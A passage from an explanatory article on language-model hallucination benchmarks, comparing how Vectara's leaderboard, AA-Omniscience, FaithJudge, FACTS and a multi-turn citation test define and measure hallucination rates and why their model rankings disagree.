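| Declined | 240 | 0 |
| Rate by Vectara's rule | 60/760 = 8% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Rate by AA-Omniscience's rule | 60/300 = 20% | 60/60 = 100% |

Both generators made 60 errors, but B looks slightly better by Vectara's rule and far worse by the other rule. A gap between a model's two published rates therefore doesn't show that it hallucinates more in one setting.

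The latest results show the same effect. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of the questions. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions it can't answer. A low rate on this test is evidence of caution, and a model can achieve it while knowing very little.

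Vectara's launch figures include none of the models now leading AA-Omniscience, which didn't exist at the time, so the two sets of results can't give a rank correlation.

### When a detector produces the ranking

Vectara's rates also depend on HHEM's accuracy, because they include its false alarms and leave out the hallucinations it misses. If HHEM catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 8% of one model's clean summaries, a true rate of 4% is measured as 0.8 × 4% + 0.08 × 96%, or 10.9%. If it wrongly flags only 3% of another model's clean summaries, perhaps because that model copies more of the article's wording, a true rate of 8% is measured as 9.2%. The model that hallucinates twice as often then appears better. Testing more articles would not fix this, because the error comes from the detector.

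Vectara's own researchers acknowledge that such detectors have limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes HHEM's leaderboard and introduces a replacement scorer, FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes human-annotated hallucinations. The paper reports that these examples substantially improve FaithJudge's evaluations. FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covers summarization, question answering and data-to-text generation.

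The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models, three of which also took the FACTS tests:

| Model | FaithJudge hallucination rate | FACTS grounding accuracy | FACTS accuracy from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 45.6% | 51.5% |

Three models are too few for a useful correlation, but the closed-domain and open-domain results disagree here. GPT-4.1 is the worst of the three on both closed-domain tests, which use different documents and judges, yet it is well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answer from memory.

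### Long conversations with and without search

Short factual questions are only one kind of open-domain work. Fan and colleagues tested models on three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote the user's follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the programming conversations. An automated judge then searched for each source, read the full text where possible, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim.

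The rate's denominator differs again. In the first three fields, the rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test, with up to five claims sampled from each response. In programming, it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or similar error. The overall rate is the plain average over the four fields, so it mixes claim-level and response-level rates.

Fan and colleagues tested two configurations both with and without web search:

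| | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, without search | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Overall, with search | 38.2% | 30.2% |
| Research questions: bad reference, without search | 28.1% | 38.6% |
| Research questions: bad reference, with search | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Research questions: unsupported content, without search | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Research questions: unsupported content, with search | 51.6% | 29.5% |

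GPT-5.2 has the lower hallucination rate without search, but Claude has the lower rate with it. The order also reverses when programming is excluded: GPT-5.2 averages 61% without search and 46% with it, while Claude averages 71% and 31%. Someone who tested the models only from memory would therefore have chosen the wrong one for use with search. Search nearly eliminates bad references for both models, so with search the models differ in how often a real source fails to support the claim attached to it, which is much closer to a closed-domain error.

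Part of Claude's advantage may come from its choice of sources. It cites encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cites research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open. A closed-domain test would give both models the same readable text and might show a smaller gap. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of the decisions about content, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 93%. This check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions.

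Results also vary between open-domain tests. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31% of the FACTS questions correctly from memory, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 76%. But their hallucination rates on HalluHard without search are almost the same, at 60.0% and 61.9%. A closed-domain score is unlikely to predict both results.

The distinction between closed-domain and open-domain settings is also less clear in conversations, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it reads. In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rise in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappear.
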